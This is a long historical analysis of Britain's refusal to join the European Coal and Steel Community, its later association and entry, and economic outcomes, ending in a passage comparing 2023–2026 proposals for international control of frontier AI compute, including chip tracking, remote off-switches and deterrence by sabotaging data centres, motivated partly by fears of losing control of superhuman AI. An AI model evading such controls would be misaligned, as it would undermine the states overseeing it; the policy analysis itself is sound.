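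The National Coal Board would probably have counted as a firm, since Article 80 covered any enterprise that produced coal or steel, whoever owned it. The miners' union would not have counted as one. Unions had seats on a consultative committee, which represented producers, workers, and consumers and dealers equally, but they could not bring a case to annul a decision.

The judges could not generally review the High Authority's economic judgement. A British government that appealed against a price because it thought the price unwise would have lost, unless it could show abuse of power or a clear misreading of the treaty. The decision would also have stayed in force during the appeal unless the Court suspended it.

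Article 37 came closest to meeting Cripps's objection that an authority for two industries would not see the effect on the rest of the economy. A state could complain that the High Authority's action or inaction threatened "fundamental and persistent disturbances" in its economy. The High Authority then had to obtain the Council's opinion and decide on a remedy. If it refused, the state could go to the Court, which in such cases could examine whether the reasons were sufficient. As a member, Britain would have had a hearing on the question Cripps raised, but it would have had to convince judges rather than cast a veto.

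### Whether it could close a pit

No article of the treaty the Six signed allowed the High Authority to order a pit or a steelworks to close. Cripps had described an official putting a whole coalfield out of production, but he was speaking before the Six had negotiated the treaty.

A pit could still have closed because of the treaty. Suppose a Welsh mine lost money and the National Coal Board wanted to modernise it. Ruhr coal could now enter Britain duty-free, and Article 4 banned subsidies, so the government could not have covered the losses. The High Authority could ask to see the investment programme and publish an opinion on it, which the Board could normally ignore. But if the High Authority found that the project would need a subsidy or protection that broke the treaty, its opinion became binding, and the Board could use only its own funds. The Board might have kept the mine going with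 profits from other mines, or closed it. The decision would have been British, but the High Authority would have removed some of the alternatives to closure.

The danger was therefore foreign competition, not the order to close that Cripps had imagined. Britain faced competition even as a non-member, but joining the Community would have removed its tariff and subsidies and made that competition harder to resist at home.

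The negotiators tried to limit the damage. If new equipment approved under the High Authority's programmes put many people out of work, governments could ask the Authority for money to support, move and retrain them, but had to match what it paid. Robens told the Commons that by 1955 workers who moved to new jobs got free travel, a guaranteed house and about £200 for each family.

### The other British objections

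Public ownership was safe because Article 83 left it to each country, but the Board would have had trouble as a monopoly. Article 66 let the High Authority address recommendations to any enterprise, public or private, with a dominant position in a large part of the common market. If the enterprise ignored them, the High Authority could set its prices or production programme after consulting the government. The Board was an obvious candidate for such recommendations because it dug nearly all the coal in the largest coal-producing country. The fear for the nationalised mines therefore had some basis, though nobody gave this reason in the June debate.

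British officials had worried in May about wage bargaining, but the treaty left existing methods of fixing pay in place. The High Authority could intervene mainly where firms or governments used abnormally low wages to undercut competitors.

The Ministry of Defence got less, since no article let a state subsidise an uneconomic steelworks because it might need the plant in wartime. On the Commonwealth, the treaty applied only to members' European territories, and governments mostly kept control of their trade policy towards other countries. But a member had to share with its partners any trade preference it enjoyed in overseas territories under its own jurisdiction, so British steel would have had to compete on equal terms with German and French steel in the colonies, though apparently not in the self-governing Dominions.

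Hogg had called the plan a limited experiment that its members could end. The Six instead concluded their treaty for fifty years, with no clause allowing one member to leave early. Kirkpatrick's warning in May 1950 about passing "the point of no return" fairly described that commitment. The penalties for a disobedient state were light, though. The High Authority could fine firms, and national courts would collect the money. Against a government, it could only withhold payments or let other members retaliate, and both measures required the approval of two-thirds of the Council.

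### What Britain's vote would have been worth

Article 28 gave extra weight in the Council to countries that each produced at least 20 per cent of the Community's coal and steel by value. A proposal from the High Authority passed if a majority of all the ministers supported it, including the minister of at least one of these large producers. If the ministers divided equally and the High Authority maintained its proposal after a second reading, the support of two large producers was enough to pass it.

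Britain would have qualified easily. The table uses the output figures British officials had in May 1950. It adds a steel total for the Six of about 30 million tons, which the Gisborne Herald reported that June (Papers Past). It assumes the Six mined 220 million tons of coal, because Sandys told the Commons in 1955 that they mined slightly more than Britain.

| Share of production | Steel, Six only | Coal, Six only | Steel, with Britain | Coal, with Britain |
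| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | – | – | 34% | 49% |
| West Germany | 37% | 48% | 24% | 24% |
| France | 30% | 24% | 20% | 12% |

The treaty counted value rather than tons, so Britain's share depends on prices. If a ton of coal and a ton of steel each cost the same in every country, Britain's share by value must fall between its 34 per cent of the steel and its 49 per cent of the coal. British steel was cheaper than most continental steel, which would lower the figure, but Britain would have fallen under 20 per cent only if its prices had been less than half of continental prices.

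France's position is more surprising. Among the Six it was comfortably above the threshold, but with Britain inside it would have had between 12 and 20 per cent. Higher French prices, or counting the Saar's output as French, might have lifted it back above the threshold. France is unlikely to have signed a treaty that left its own status in doubt, so the negotiators would probably have chosen a lower threshold if Britain had taken part.

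Suppose the threshold had stayed at 20 per cent, only Britain and West Germany reached it, and the High Authority proposed steel quotas during a slump. Four of the seven ministers would have to agree. If Britain objected but West Germany, France, Italy and Belgium approved, the quotas would pass, and British mills would have to obey them or pay fines of up to the value of the steel they made above their quotas. If West Germany objected too, the quotas would fail even with five votes in favour, because neither large producer would have approved them. If France also reached the threshold, Britain would need both France and West Germany to block the quotas this way. Failing that, it could block them with any three allies.

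Britain would therefore have had more influence than the Netherlands but no veto over quotas. Eden had wanted to know in June 1950 whether votes would reflect output, and under the treaty they did so only slightly. The civilian author at the Ministry of Defence had reason to fear that needier competitors would outvote Britain. The tie-breaking rule, which helped France and West Germany among six members, would rarely have applied among seven.

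In some cases, though, Britain might have wanted the High Authority to act. The Treasury had concluded in its paper of 11 May that British steel would gain if the Authority shared out orders by capacity in bad years. Article 58 offered something similar. Quotas had to be fair, and the High Authority could tax firms that produced too much and use the money to support those that produced too little. But if the High Authority refused to impose quotas, ministers could compel it only by a unanimous vote, so Britain would have found it harder to obtain this protection than to help block it.

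### The refusal after 1951

The Conservatives won the general election of October 1951, and Churchill became prime minister again, with Eden as foreign secretary. They had been willing to help negotiate the treaty, and they could now read the finished text. Under Article 98 any European state could ask to join, on terms that the members set unanimously. The treaty contained some of the safeguards that Eden had asked for in 1950, but the new government did not apply to join.

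In the debate of 21 February 1955, Sandys said the two parties had differed in 1950 only over whether to attend the conference. Both, he said, had agreed that Britain must keep "complete freedom" over its economic policies, so full membership was "out of the question". Hogg had insisted in 1950 that the Conservatives, then in opposition, would have accepted the aim sincerely, which is hard to reconcile with Sandys's account. Legge-Bourke recalled in 1955 that he and five other Conservatives had refused to support their party's motion because they disliked its "supranational flavour". By then ministers had adopted much the same view. Robens said that many Europeans had believed the Conservatives favoured a united Europe and felt the new government had thrown a bucket of cold water over them.

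The objection to prior commitment can explain the decision of 2 June 1950, but not why Britain stayed out over the next four years. Nobody was then asking it to accept a principle before seeing the details, and both parties still refused to join. Robens continued to defend Labour's original reason, saying that the government could have attended a conference at which the supranational authority was open for discussion. He was probably right about attendance, but the later refusal suggests that Britain would still have stayed out of the resulting treaty unless its delegates had won much larger changes than the Dutch did.

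Ministers also had less reason to join by then, because they could see how the Community worked and deal with it from outside. British visitors reported that the High Authority had large powers and some trouble using them. Robens described three big organisations, including the Ruhr coal sellers and the Brussels steel cartel, whose published prices were strangely similar because they had agreed on them. The High Authority had mostly failed to stop such agreements. Gilbert Mitchison, a Labour member, reported that it had checked whether 48 firms were keeping to their published prices and found more or less serious irregularities at 35. Both men admired the officials in Luxembourg, so their reports of failure carry some weight. Their accounts of a High Authority struggling to control the steelmakers made the oligarchy that Edelman had feared look less likely.

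### Monnet's offer and the modest reply

When the Community was founded, the British government said it wanted "an intimate and enduring association". On 1 September 1952 Britain opened a delegation at the High Authority's seat, led by the businessman Sir Cecil Weir. Monnet, now the High Authority's president, wanted something more definite. In a letter of 24 December 1953 he proposed an association in which Britain and the Community would reduce or remove the barriers between their markets and accept common rules for their trade policies in coal and steel.

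The government considered this for months and then proposed less. Sandys told the Commons it was too soon to settle the final form of the relationship. He preferred machinery for discussion, which might lead to closer cooperation as the two sides got used to each other. He called this the empirical British approach, in contrast to the continent's more legal one. Monnet was already familiar with this approach. Mitchison recalled him saying that the British could not be bound much at the start, but would come closer if the scheme worked. Schuman had made nearly the same prediction to journalists in 1950.

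There was also a commercial reason. Aubrey Jones, a Conservative with connections to the steel industry, told the House, speaking for himself, what removing barriers would mean. Britain had introduced its steel tariff in the 1930s partly because the industry faced extinction, and might need one again for national security. In 1955 it was also restricting exports of coal and steel because both were scarce, and he thought free exports would endanger full employment. If trade became completely free, British coal and steel prices would have to follow continental policy. He would accept lower barriers but not their elimination, which he thought possible only between countries that formed one political unit.

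The Iron and Steel Federation, the steel companies' trade association, also objected to the form of Monnet's proposal. According to Mitchison, it disliked codes and preferred to see how the arrangement worked before binding itself. Sandys said the government had consulted the National Coal Board and the Iron and Steel Board throughout. The latter supervised the steel industry after the Conservatives began returning it to private owners. He did not tell the House what either board had advised. The chairmen of both boards signed the agreement beside him, a sign of how far ministers depended on their consent.

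By then Sandys had moved to the Ministry of Housing, but he kept charge of the negotiation. According to Hansard's *European Coal and Steel Community*, he settled the main points with Dirk Spierenburg, a member of the High Authority, in London in December 1954, while the Community's ministers met in Luxembourg. The parties signed on 21 December. Four years earlier Sandys had put his name to a plan to abolish all coal and steel tariffs among its members, but he now assured the Commons that Britain had made "no commitment to reduce our steel tariff".

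### How the association worked

The Foreign Office's *Agreement concerning the relations between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1956) contains the agreement and its accompanying letters. Britain and the High Authority would each send up to four people to a standing Council of Association. Britain promised to include a minister whenever possible, and one member each from the Coal Board and the Iron and Steel Board. The two sides would exchange information about supplies, prices, subsidies, investment, research and workers' safety. They would not discuss questions that employers and unions normally settled between themselves, such as pay.

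| | Members of the Community | Britain under the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tariffs on coal and steel | Abolished among members | Examined on request, with no duty to change them |
| New trade restrictions in a slump | Members could not restrict trade with each other | Consultation first if practicable, then freedom to act |
| Decisions | High Authority could bind firms | None binding on Britain |
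| Ministers | A vote in the Council | Special meetings with the Council, without a vote |
| Court | States and firms could sue | No access under the agreement |

In 1950 Lancaster had raised the danger that the Six would shut out British coal. Under the 1954 agreement, if the Community decided during a slump to restrict imports from Britain, it had to bring the matter before the Council of Association first, or immediately afterwards if there was no time. British representatives could argue against the restriction and suggest joint action, but the Community could still go ahead. Sandys said explicitly that both sides remained free to act after consultation, which protected British restrictions as much as continental ones. As a member of the Community, Britain could have challenged such a restriction as a breach of the treaty.

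Tariffs were harder still to discuss. The agreement let either side ask the Council of Association to examine them and propose reductions. But three days before it was signed, the High Authority and the Community's ministers signed a protocol restricting its use. During the Community's transitional period, the High Authority could not even try to formulate tariff proposals with Britain unless the six governments unanimously instructed it to. Any one of the Six could therefore block a joint proposal to lower tariffs with Britain, which had stayed out of the Community partly to keep a veto over its own industry.

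The agreement also did little for the democratic principle that Attlee's ministers had defended. British ministers remained responsible to the Commons for what they did in the Council of Association. But apart from an annual report, the Council's proceedings and papers were secret unless both sides agreed to publish them. Legge-Bourke complained in the debate that the papers were secret. The Assembly, by contrast, questioned the High Authority and debated its report in open session.

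Few other speakers objected. Robens called the agreement a "model" that Britain could apply quickly to any further communities the continent created, and promised that Labour would not force a vote. Clement Davies, still the Liberal leader, thought Sandys had taken only a small step, and he hoped for a much bigger one soon.

The last of the six governments ratified the agreement in September 1955, and it came into force on the 23rd. At the end of October, a Foreign Office minister told a member who asked about results that there were none yet because the Council had not met (Hansard (1955)). René Mayer, who had succeeded Monnet as president of the High Authority, gave the inaugural address on 17 November. According to CVCE, the two sides then set up permanent committees for coal, steel and trade relations.

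In June 1960 an MP asked the government how successful the association had been. Robert Allan replied for the Foreign Office that the Council had "proved useful for discussion" of coal and steel problems. He named no tariff it had lowered and no slump or shortage it had helped to manage. He added that moving from association to membership of the Coal and Steel Community would depend on a wider European settlement (Hansard (1960)).

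## What staying out cost, and entry in 1973

In June 1955, six months after Britain signed the association agreement, the foreign ministers of the Six met at Messina in Sicily. They decided to create a market "free from all customs duties and all quantitative restrictions" (quoted in Uz Hançarlı). They invited Britain to help draft the scheme and, unlike France in 1950, did not require it to accept any principle first. The government sent Russell Bretherton, a Board of Trade official, but withdrew him in November.

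The Six signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957, which created the European Economic Community, or Common Market. Britain helped found a looser group, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), and belonged to it from 1960 to 1973. Britain applied to join the Six in 1961 and again in 1967, but the French president, Charles de Gaulle, blocked both applications. It joined on 1 January 1973, after de Gaulle had left office, and had to accept the coal and steel treaty more or less as the Six had written it.

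The terms of entry were mild for steel. The state had renationalised most of the industry in 1967 under the British Steel Corporation, which held about 16 per cent of the Community's steelmaking capacity. The European Commission, which had inherited the High Authority's powers, gave special scrutiny to any merger that produced a group with more than 13 per cent. According to a 1975 written answer in Hansard, the entry negotiations made clear that nobody questioned the Corporation's size and that the Commission could not stop British firms from building new capacity. The Coal and Steel Community treaty expired in 2002, after fifty years, and coal and steel came under the general European rules.

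### Steel inside and outside the Community

The table uses figures that the Department of Industry gave the Commons (Hansard, 1979). It starts in 1952, the last full year before the Six opened their common market in steel.

| Million tonnes | Output 1952 | Output 1960 | Output 1972 | Exports 1952 | Exports 1960 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 16.7 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| West Germany | 15.8 | 34.1 | 43.7 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
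| France | 10.9 | 17.3 | 24.1 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Italy | 3.6 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

In the 1950s British steel output grew by 48 per cent, not far behind France's 59 per cent. West Germany more than doubled its output, but it had begun the decade with spare plant and a legal ceiling on production. The serious gap opened in the twelve years after 1960, when output grew by 2 per cent in Britain, 28 per cent in West Germany and 39 per cent in France. Country figures in Hansard (1977) show the Six's combined output rising from 73 million tonnes in 1960 to 109 million in 1970. Britain's share of the seven countries' output fell from 25 to 20 per cent over that decade.

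The Coal and Steel Community does not fit the timing of the fall in Britain's share of world output very well as a cause. According to Hansard (1978), that share fell from 9.9 per cent in 1949 to 7.5 per cent in 1951, before the Community existed, probably because other countries were still rebuilding. It was still 7.4 per cent in 1960, after seven years of the common market in steel, and then fell to 6.0 per cent by 1965. A defender of the Community could answer that steelworks take years to plan and build, so the benefits of a bigger home market would come late. That is possible, but it makes the claim hard to check.

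Steel output grew much faster in some of Britain's EFTA partners, which also stayed out of the Community. Between 1958 and 1970, according to Hansard (1971), crude steel output grew by 7.1 per cent a year in Sweden, 6.5 in Switzerland and 6.0 in Denmark, against 3.0 in Britain. These three countries had much smaller industries, which can grow quickly from one new plant, so the comparison shows only that steel output could grow outside the Community.

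Export figures support the same conclusion. *Iron and Steel* (Kravis and Lipsey, 1971), part of a study of trade and prices for the American National Bureau of Economic Research, gives each country's share, by value, of the main industrial countries' steel exports. Britain's share fell from 14.7 per cent in 1953 to 9.1 per cent in 1964, while the Six had about 54 per cent at both dates. Japan's share rose from 5.4 to 13.6 per cent, and the United States' fell from 20 to 10 per cent. So Britain lost ground mainly to Japan, which was also outside the Coal and Steel Community.

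That share needs careful reading because almost half of what the Six exported went to one another. In 1963 a third of all the steel exports in the study went to Community countries. Other members supplied 78 per cent of that trade and Britain 4.5 per cent, which was about 15 per cent of British steel exports. Britain's small share cannot all be the result of staying out of the Community, because Britain had sold little steel there in 1949 too, when only a quarter of its direct exports went to Europe. Early in 1964 the Community raised its tariffs on most steel from outside, and British mills had to pay them.

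The price evidence shows little difference between Britain and the Community. With 1962 set at 100, Kravis and Lipsey's export price indexes were 99 for Britain and 101 for the Community in 1953, 110 and 118 in 1957, and 104 for both in 1964. The indexes track changes in prices, not their levels, and leave out tariffs, so they would not capture a British exporter's disadvantage at the German border. Reginald Maudling, the Paymaster General, compared price levels in a short answer in Hansard (1959). He said British home prices were above continental prices for Bessemer steel and below them for open-hearth steel, the two main types at the time. In 1950 the government had claimed a clearer advantage for Britain. Maudling also said that continental export prices fell sharply in the 1958 recession and British ones fell less, which fits a contemporary complaint that British mills would not cut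 prices to keep their plants busy.

### What membership added to growth

Economic historians have mostly found that the Coal and Steel Community did little for its own members. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, call the opening of the common market in February 1953 mainly symbolic, since no tariffs or quotas were protecting these markets at the time. They cite William Diebold, who in 1959 found little evidence that the Community had changed the pattern of production or trade, and John Gillingham, who concluded in 1991 that its economic impact "was slight". CVCE's *The ECSC’s economic and social role* gives the opposite view, that trade in coal and steel among the Six rose substantially once they had abolished duties and quotas. The two accounts are closer than they look, because steel trade was growing between most industrial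 countries, including ones with no treaty between them, so a rise among the Six does not show that the treaty caused it.

For the Common Market, *The Growth Effects of EU Membership for the UK* (Crafts, 2016) reviews the estimates, and the most useful come from two methods.

*Economic Growth and European Integration*, by Campos, Coricelli and Moretti, compares Britain's growth after entry with that of a mixture of countries that did not join, weighted to match Britain as closely as possible before 1973. After ten years, British income per head was 8.6 per cent higher than the mixture's. The paper's figure for the whole period is 23.7 per cent, but Crafts warns that such estimates become less reliable the further they run from entry.

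The second method estimates the effect of membership through trade. Statistical models of trade between pairs of countries imply that a country in EFTA trades 41 per cent less with the members of the European Union than it would as a member. Those members accounted for 51.4 per cent of British trade in 1988, so staying out would have reduced Britain's total trade by about 21 per cent. Other research suggests that each 1 per cent of trade is worth between 0.5 and 0.75 per cent of income. Using the lower figure, Crafts estimated that staying out would have reduced income by 10.6 per cent. The two methods are very different, so their similar answers offer some reassurance, but both compare joining with not joining in 1973, and neither measures the effect of refusing the Schuman Plan in 1950.

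In a footnote, Crafts puts Britain's gain from membership at perhaps 0.7 per cent a year for about fifteen years after entry, and cites work by Andrea Boltho and Barry Eichengreen for a similar boost to the Six in the fifteen years before 1973. At that rate the gain adds up to about 11 per cent of income. If Britain had joined the Common Market at the start and gained as much as the others, it would have been roughly a tenth richer in 1973, and the difference would have disappeared by the late 1980s as Britain's actual income caught up. This arithmetic is rough and assumes a lot, but it agrees with Crafts's later finding that membership raised the level of British income, not its long-run growth rate.

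Nauro Campos and Fabrizio Coricelli, in the World Economic Forum's *Why did Britain join the EU?* (2015), judge that Britain entered later than it should have, at an unfavourable time, and paid more than it needed to. They blame the rival model of integration that Britain chose to sponsor in the later 1950s. But Britain could have refused the Schuman Plan in 1950 and still signed the Treaty of Rome, so the 11 per cent counts against that refusal only to the extent that it led Britain to stay out of the treaty.

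### Causes at home

The British steel industry had problems that staying out did not cause. According to *British Steel plc*, a company history, its firms had been cautious since the 1920s and refused any cooperation that might threaten their separate identities. They entered the 1960s fragmented, while some continental rivals had deep-water harbours for high-grade ore. Kravis and Lipsey add that steel sheet was so scarce that British firms worked under an informal limit on exports until 1961. Membership would not have given British mills more sheet to sell in Germany.

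Changes of ownership are another popular explanation, but the output figures do not link either private or state ownership with success or failure. The state took the companies over in 1951, the Conservatives began selling them back two years later, and Labour nationalised the larger ones again in 1967. Output grew quickly between 1952 and 1960, when the firms were mostly returning to private owners. It then fell slightly under private ownership from 1960 to 1967, and rose by 4 per cent in the first five years of the Corporation. Uncertainty about ownership may have done harm, because a board that expects to lose its company has less reason to build a new works, but output figures cannot show that.

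France is the best evidence against attributing too much to membership. In 1966, after thirteen years of the common market, French firms needed 16.4 hours of labour to make a ton of steel, German firms 12.7 and Italian firms 10.0. Alter and Steinberg attribute the French figure to a failure to specialise and a refusal to close old plant, which government subsidies and cheap loans made possible. Italy grew fastest behind tariffs and heavy public investment, for which it had negotiated exceptions. Each government's domestic policy accounts for much of the difference between members.

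Crafts gives the strongest reason to treat staying out and domestic weakness as connected causes. He argues that foreign competition corrected some of the bad management and poor industrial relations that had held British firms back, which suggests that protection had helped those faults survive. The average effective rate of protection fell from 9.3 per cent in 1968 to 4.7 per cent in 1979 and 1.2 per cent in 1986. In industries where protection fell by ten points or more, annual productivity growth sped up by an extra 1.4 percentage points.

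This is harder to apply to steel. Steelmakers in the Six were content to divide up their markets, so Britain would not have met much competition from them in the 1950s. Britain joined about a year before the world steel crisis. British output fell by 28 per cent between 1970 and 1975, while French and West German output each fell by about 10 per cent. By 1980 British output was below 12 million tonnes, according to Tata Steel's *A history of positive response*. Entry did not close the gap with the continent, which suggests that most of the gap had domestic causes.

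### The coal crisis of 1959

Cripps warned the Commons in 1950 about a supranational body that could put a whole coalfield out of production. The High Authority's first big chance to restrict production came at the end of the decade, when customers turned to oil and cheap American coal. Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported 14 million surplus tons in the Ruhr, where 20,000 miners had lost their jobs, and 7 million tons in Belgium. The High Authority asked the Council of Ministers to agree that there was a "manifest crisis". With that agreement, the High Authority could have set production quotas and restricted imports under Article 58.

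The ministers met in Strasbourg on 14 May 1959 and rejected the High Authority's plan. Laybourn (1959) reported in Le Monde, in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, that France, Germany and Italy voted against it and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted in favour. The Luxembourg minister decided only after the chairman had pressed him several times. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* says instead that all six governments opposed direct intervention, but the Le Monde account is more specific and dates from two days after the meeting.

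Each opponent had its own reason. Ludwig Erhard, the West German economics minister, disliked quotas and preferred a tariff on coal from outside the Community. Italy wanted to go on buying American coal. The French had hinted beforehand that they might disobey an order to cut production, saying this would mean "exporting unemployment into France". Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, told journalists that a supranational authority had no business restricting the output of individual firms, much as British ministers had said of the French plan nine years earlier.

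The High Authority needed a majority that included a large producer, so it would have won if either France or West Germany had joined the three small countries. Italy's vote would not have been enough.

Had Britain been a member, it would have counted as a large producer under the same rules, and four of seven votes would have carried the proposal. A British minister could have imposed quotas on French and West German mines by siding with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, or defeated the proposal by voting no. Britain had feared being outvoted on coal, but on this proposal it would have had the casting vote. It also had its own mines to protect, and nobody can say which way its minister would have voted.

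Belgium had threatened to cut its coal market off from the Community if it got no help, so the ministers spent the evening working out a rescue. They raised the aid for part-time Belgian miners from 2 to 5 million dollars, enough to add 20 per cent of previous wages to their unemployment benefit until September. The Belgian government got permission to subsidise its coal. Contrary to Cripps's fear, it also decided on the pit closures itself, drawing up schemes to close them in stages, and the High Authority paid part of the labour costs.

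#### The other powers

The High Authority had no more success with steel prices. In its 1954 report, it admitted that firms broke the rules on published prices more often than they kept them. It then let them depart from their published prices by up to 2.5 per cent, but the Court struck this down after French and Italian steelmakers complained. The Court heard 226 coal and steel cases between 1953 and 1963, many of them challenges to the High Authority. Its rulings against governments could take years to have an effect. Dutch coal producers challenged a German bonus for miners in 1956 and won in 1961, but West Germany did not repeal it until 1964.

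The High Authority could sometimes overrule governments, even though ministers could ignore it on prices. When governments could not agree on a steel tariff in the autumn of 1963, it used its own powers to require protection of at least 9 per cent against steel from outside the Community. The French government objected to the method, without success.

The power that Britain had feared most came into use after it joined. In 1980 according to Tata Steel, or 1981 according to Alter and Steinberg, the Community declared a manifest crisis in steel, and the Commission set compulsory quotas for about 80 per cent of steel products. Only West Germany had opposed them. Margaret Thatcher's government evidently preferred them to the alternative. Alter and Steinberg think that governments agreed this time because rescuing their own firms had been expensive and had not worked. The treaty was also due to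 expire in 2002, so the new powers could not last. And ministers could blame the pain on unelected officials in Brussels. Critics in 1950 had worried that an unelected authority would escape responsibility for closures, but they had not foreseen that elected governments might find this convenient.

This does not prove that Attlee's ministers misread the 1950 declaration, which did not include a Council. By Alter and Steinberg's account, the Dutch insisted on one in the Paris negotiations to keep control of the High Authority, and so obtained the protection that Britain said it could not do without. The Council refused the High Authority in 1959.

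### Leadership, strategy or no great loss

Edmund Dell argued in *The Schuman Plan and the British Abdication of Leadership in Europe* (1995) that Britain gave up the leadership of Europe when it refused to join. Anthony Nutting, a former Conservative minister, had written in 1960 that the plan was Britain's most important chance to lead Europe. In his official history, *The Rise and Fall of a National Strategy* (2002), Alan Milward instead treated the refusal as part of a reasoned strategy, based on Britain's worldwide trade and connections, that later failed.

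Uz Hançarlı reports that Alan Bullock and John Young place the missed opportunity later, in 1955–57. Wolfram Kaiser argues that staying out of the Coal and Steel Community did the British economy no harm, and Gowland and colleagues think the Community's history hardly suggests a missed chance. The steel figures up to 1960 support Kaiser, but they do not bear on Dell's complaint about influence, because a country can lose its say over the rules without losing steel orders.

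Evidence of what Britain could have obtained in Paris would decide between Dell and his critics. Christopher Lord points out that France would not let the conference discuss any mechanism except a supranational one. This counts against Dell, because it limits what a British delegation could have changed. The Dutch success with the Council counts in Dell's favour. French records from June and July 1950 would settle more than another reading of the British files if they showed how far Monnet would have gone to keep a wavering Britain in the talks.

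Milward's argument that Britain had a strategy depends on whether the British files contain evidence that somebody compared the options. Officials in 1950 made serious estimates for steel but did not work out what Britain might lose by waiting. A paper from the early 1950s comparing the expected growth of Commonwealth markets with that of the Six would strengthen his case a good deal. If nobody wrote one until the Common Market was nearly finished, "strategy" overstates what Britain had. Trade figures give him some support, since Britain still sold more steel outside Europe than West Germany did in 1963, but Japan was taking the lead in those markets.

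The growth estimates support Bullock and Young, because the measurable gains came with the Common Market. Britain's main difficulty in 1955 was also new. A common external tariff would have ended its trade preferences for Commonwealth goods, and the coal and steel treaty had not required that. But Alter and Steinberg describe the 1951 treaty as the "boiler plate" text for the Common Market negotiations, so Bretherton joined people who had already worked out their institutions without Britain. Historians could test this by checking whether the clauses Britain objected to in the 1955 and 1956 drafts were mostly copied from the 1951 treaty. If they were, the refusal of 1950 cost Britain more than Bullock and Young allow.

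## Proposals to pool control of frontier AI and how leading states have answered, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, train these models for months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Since 2023 several researchers have argued that states should jointly control frontier AI, or at least the compute it needs. Some fear that companies will lose control of models more capable than people. Others worry more that the first country to build such models could dominate the rest.

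By late November 2026 neither the United States nor China had accepted an international body that could bind it. They had agreed to discuss the risks with each other and to set up a channel for warnings about serious accidents.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. By its count, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. These figures are estimates from a database of known computer clusters, which would not include a secret data centre. But the American lead over its closest allies, almost fourteen to one, is too large for gaps in the data to explain.

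### What each proposal would cost a state

Of the proposals, an inspection agency would require states to give up the least control. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies released their models.

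Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would evaluate models and accredit national regulators. He compares AI with nuclear energy because frontier training needs scarce, expensive equipment that outsiders can detect and count. A separate agreement would give states access to the best chips only if they accepted oversight of their large training runs. The American government would have to let foreigners check what its companies were doing in their data centres. But the threat of losing chips would put little pressure on Washington, because American companies design most of them.

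Belfield also proposed a joint laboratory, in which the United States would lead its allies in a public-private project for the largest training runs. Allies would contribute to the project without running it. The American government would share direction of the project, and American companies would lose some of their independence. Members could still build other models at home.

In 2023 researchers associated with Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Only the consortium would be allowed to build the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

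*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, until they know how to do so safely. It includes a full treaty text and acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, verification might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. It still recommends the treaty on the grounds that a race would be more dangerous, so anyone who doubts that danger has no reason to accept these drawbacks.

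| What states would create | What a member gives up | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An inspecting agency | Secrecy about large training runs, and freedom from common safety standards | Its companies, models and chips |
| A joint laboratory of allies | Money, compute and sole control of the shared project | The right to build models at home |
| An exclusive multinational project | The right to build the most advanced models at home | Less advanced AI, and a say in the project |
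| An international controller of compute | Control of most frontier chips, wherever they stand | A vote, and a share in the power to switch chips off |

### A High Authority for compute

The plan that borrows most from the European Coal and Steel Community is the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, proposed in *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

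The proposal starts from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected powerful states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. Each would threaten to sabotage any project that came too close, first with cyberattacks and possibly later with missile strikes on data centres. According to the proposal, this would fail for two reasons. A state could develop dangerous AI in secret. And even if every state had equally good models, each would have a reason to hand its factories, ministries and armed forces over to AI faster than its rivals did, because governments that kept people in charge would fall behind.

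The proposed remedy is an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). It would track chips from the factory to a small number of approved sites, and only those sites could carry out AI research above a set amount of compute. The IOCCR would develop advanced models there and let members use them for approved purposes, under monitoring. It could use the models itself only for limited tasks, such as making AI safer and building defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases. As the situation settled, states would regain control of more of the compute that runs the models.

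A quota system would later divide compute more in line with population and need. The United States would lose more from this than from any other part of the plan, since it has about three quarters of the compute and about 4 per cent of the world's people.

#### Who could switch it off

The IOCCR would have its own penalties. It would cut a state off from the most advanced models for a minor violation, withdraw all advanced models for a serious one, and reduce the state's general compute in the gravest cases. Heavier penalties would need more votes.

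Member states could also act without the IOCCR. The author suggests that about 30 per cent of them should be able to turn off chips remotely, though the threshold could be higher. In a body of ten members, three could then shut down a data centre, so a coalition would need eight to protect one that housed a dangerous project. Countries with hardly any compute could also shut down data centres in Virginia. As a last resort, a state with the means could bomb a facility, so the author would place the facilities far from cities.

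For the IOCCR's early years, the paper proposes a strong executive like the High Authority, checked by governments and by a parliament that could dismiss it. The 1951 treaty set up roughly this structure. The paper also compares the states' power to impose a pause with the Council of Ministers' power over the High Authority, but this comparison is weaker. A minority of ministers could sometimes block a proposal, but they could not halt production already under way. The treaty's penalties for a disobedient government were light, and it provided for nothing like remote off-switches or missiles. The IOCCR's range of powers is closer to that of the international atomic energy authority that diplomats discussed in 1946.

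#### Speed and reach

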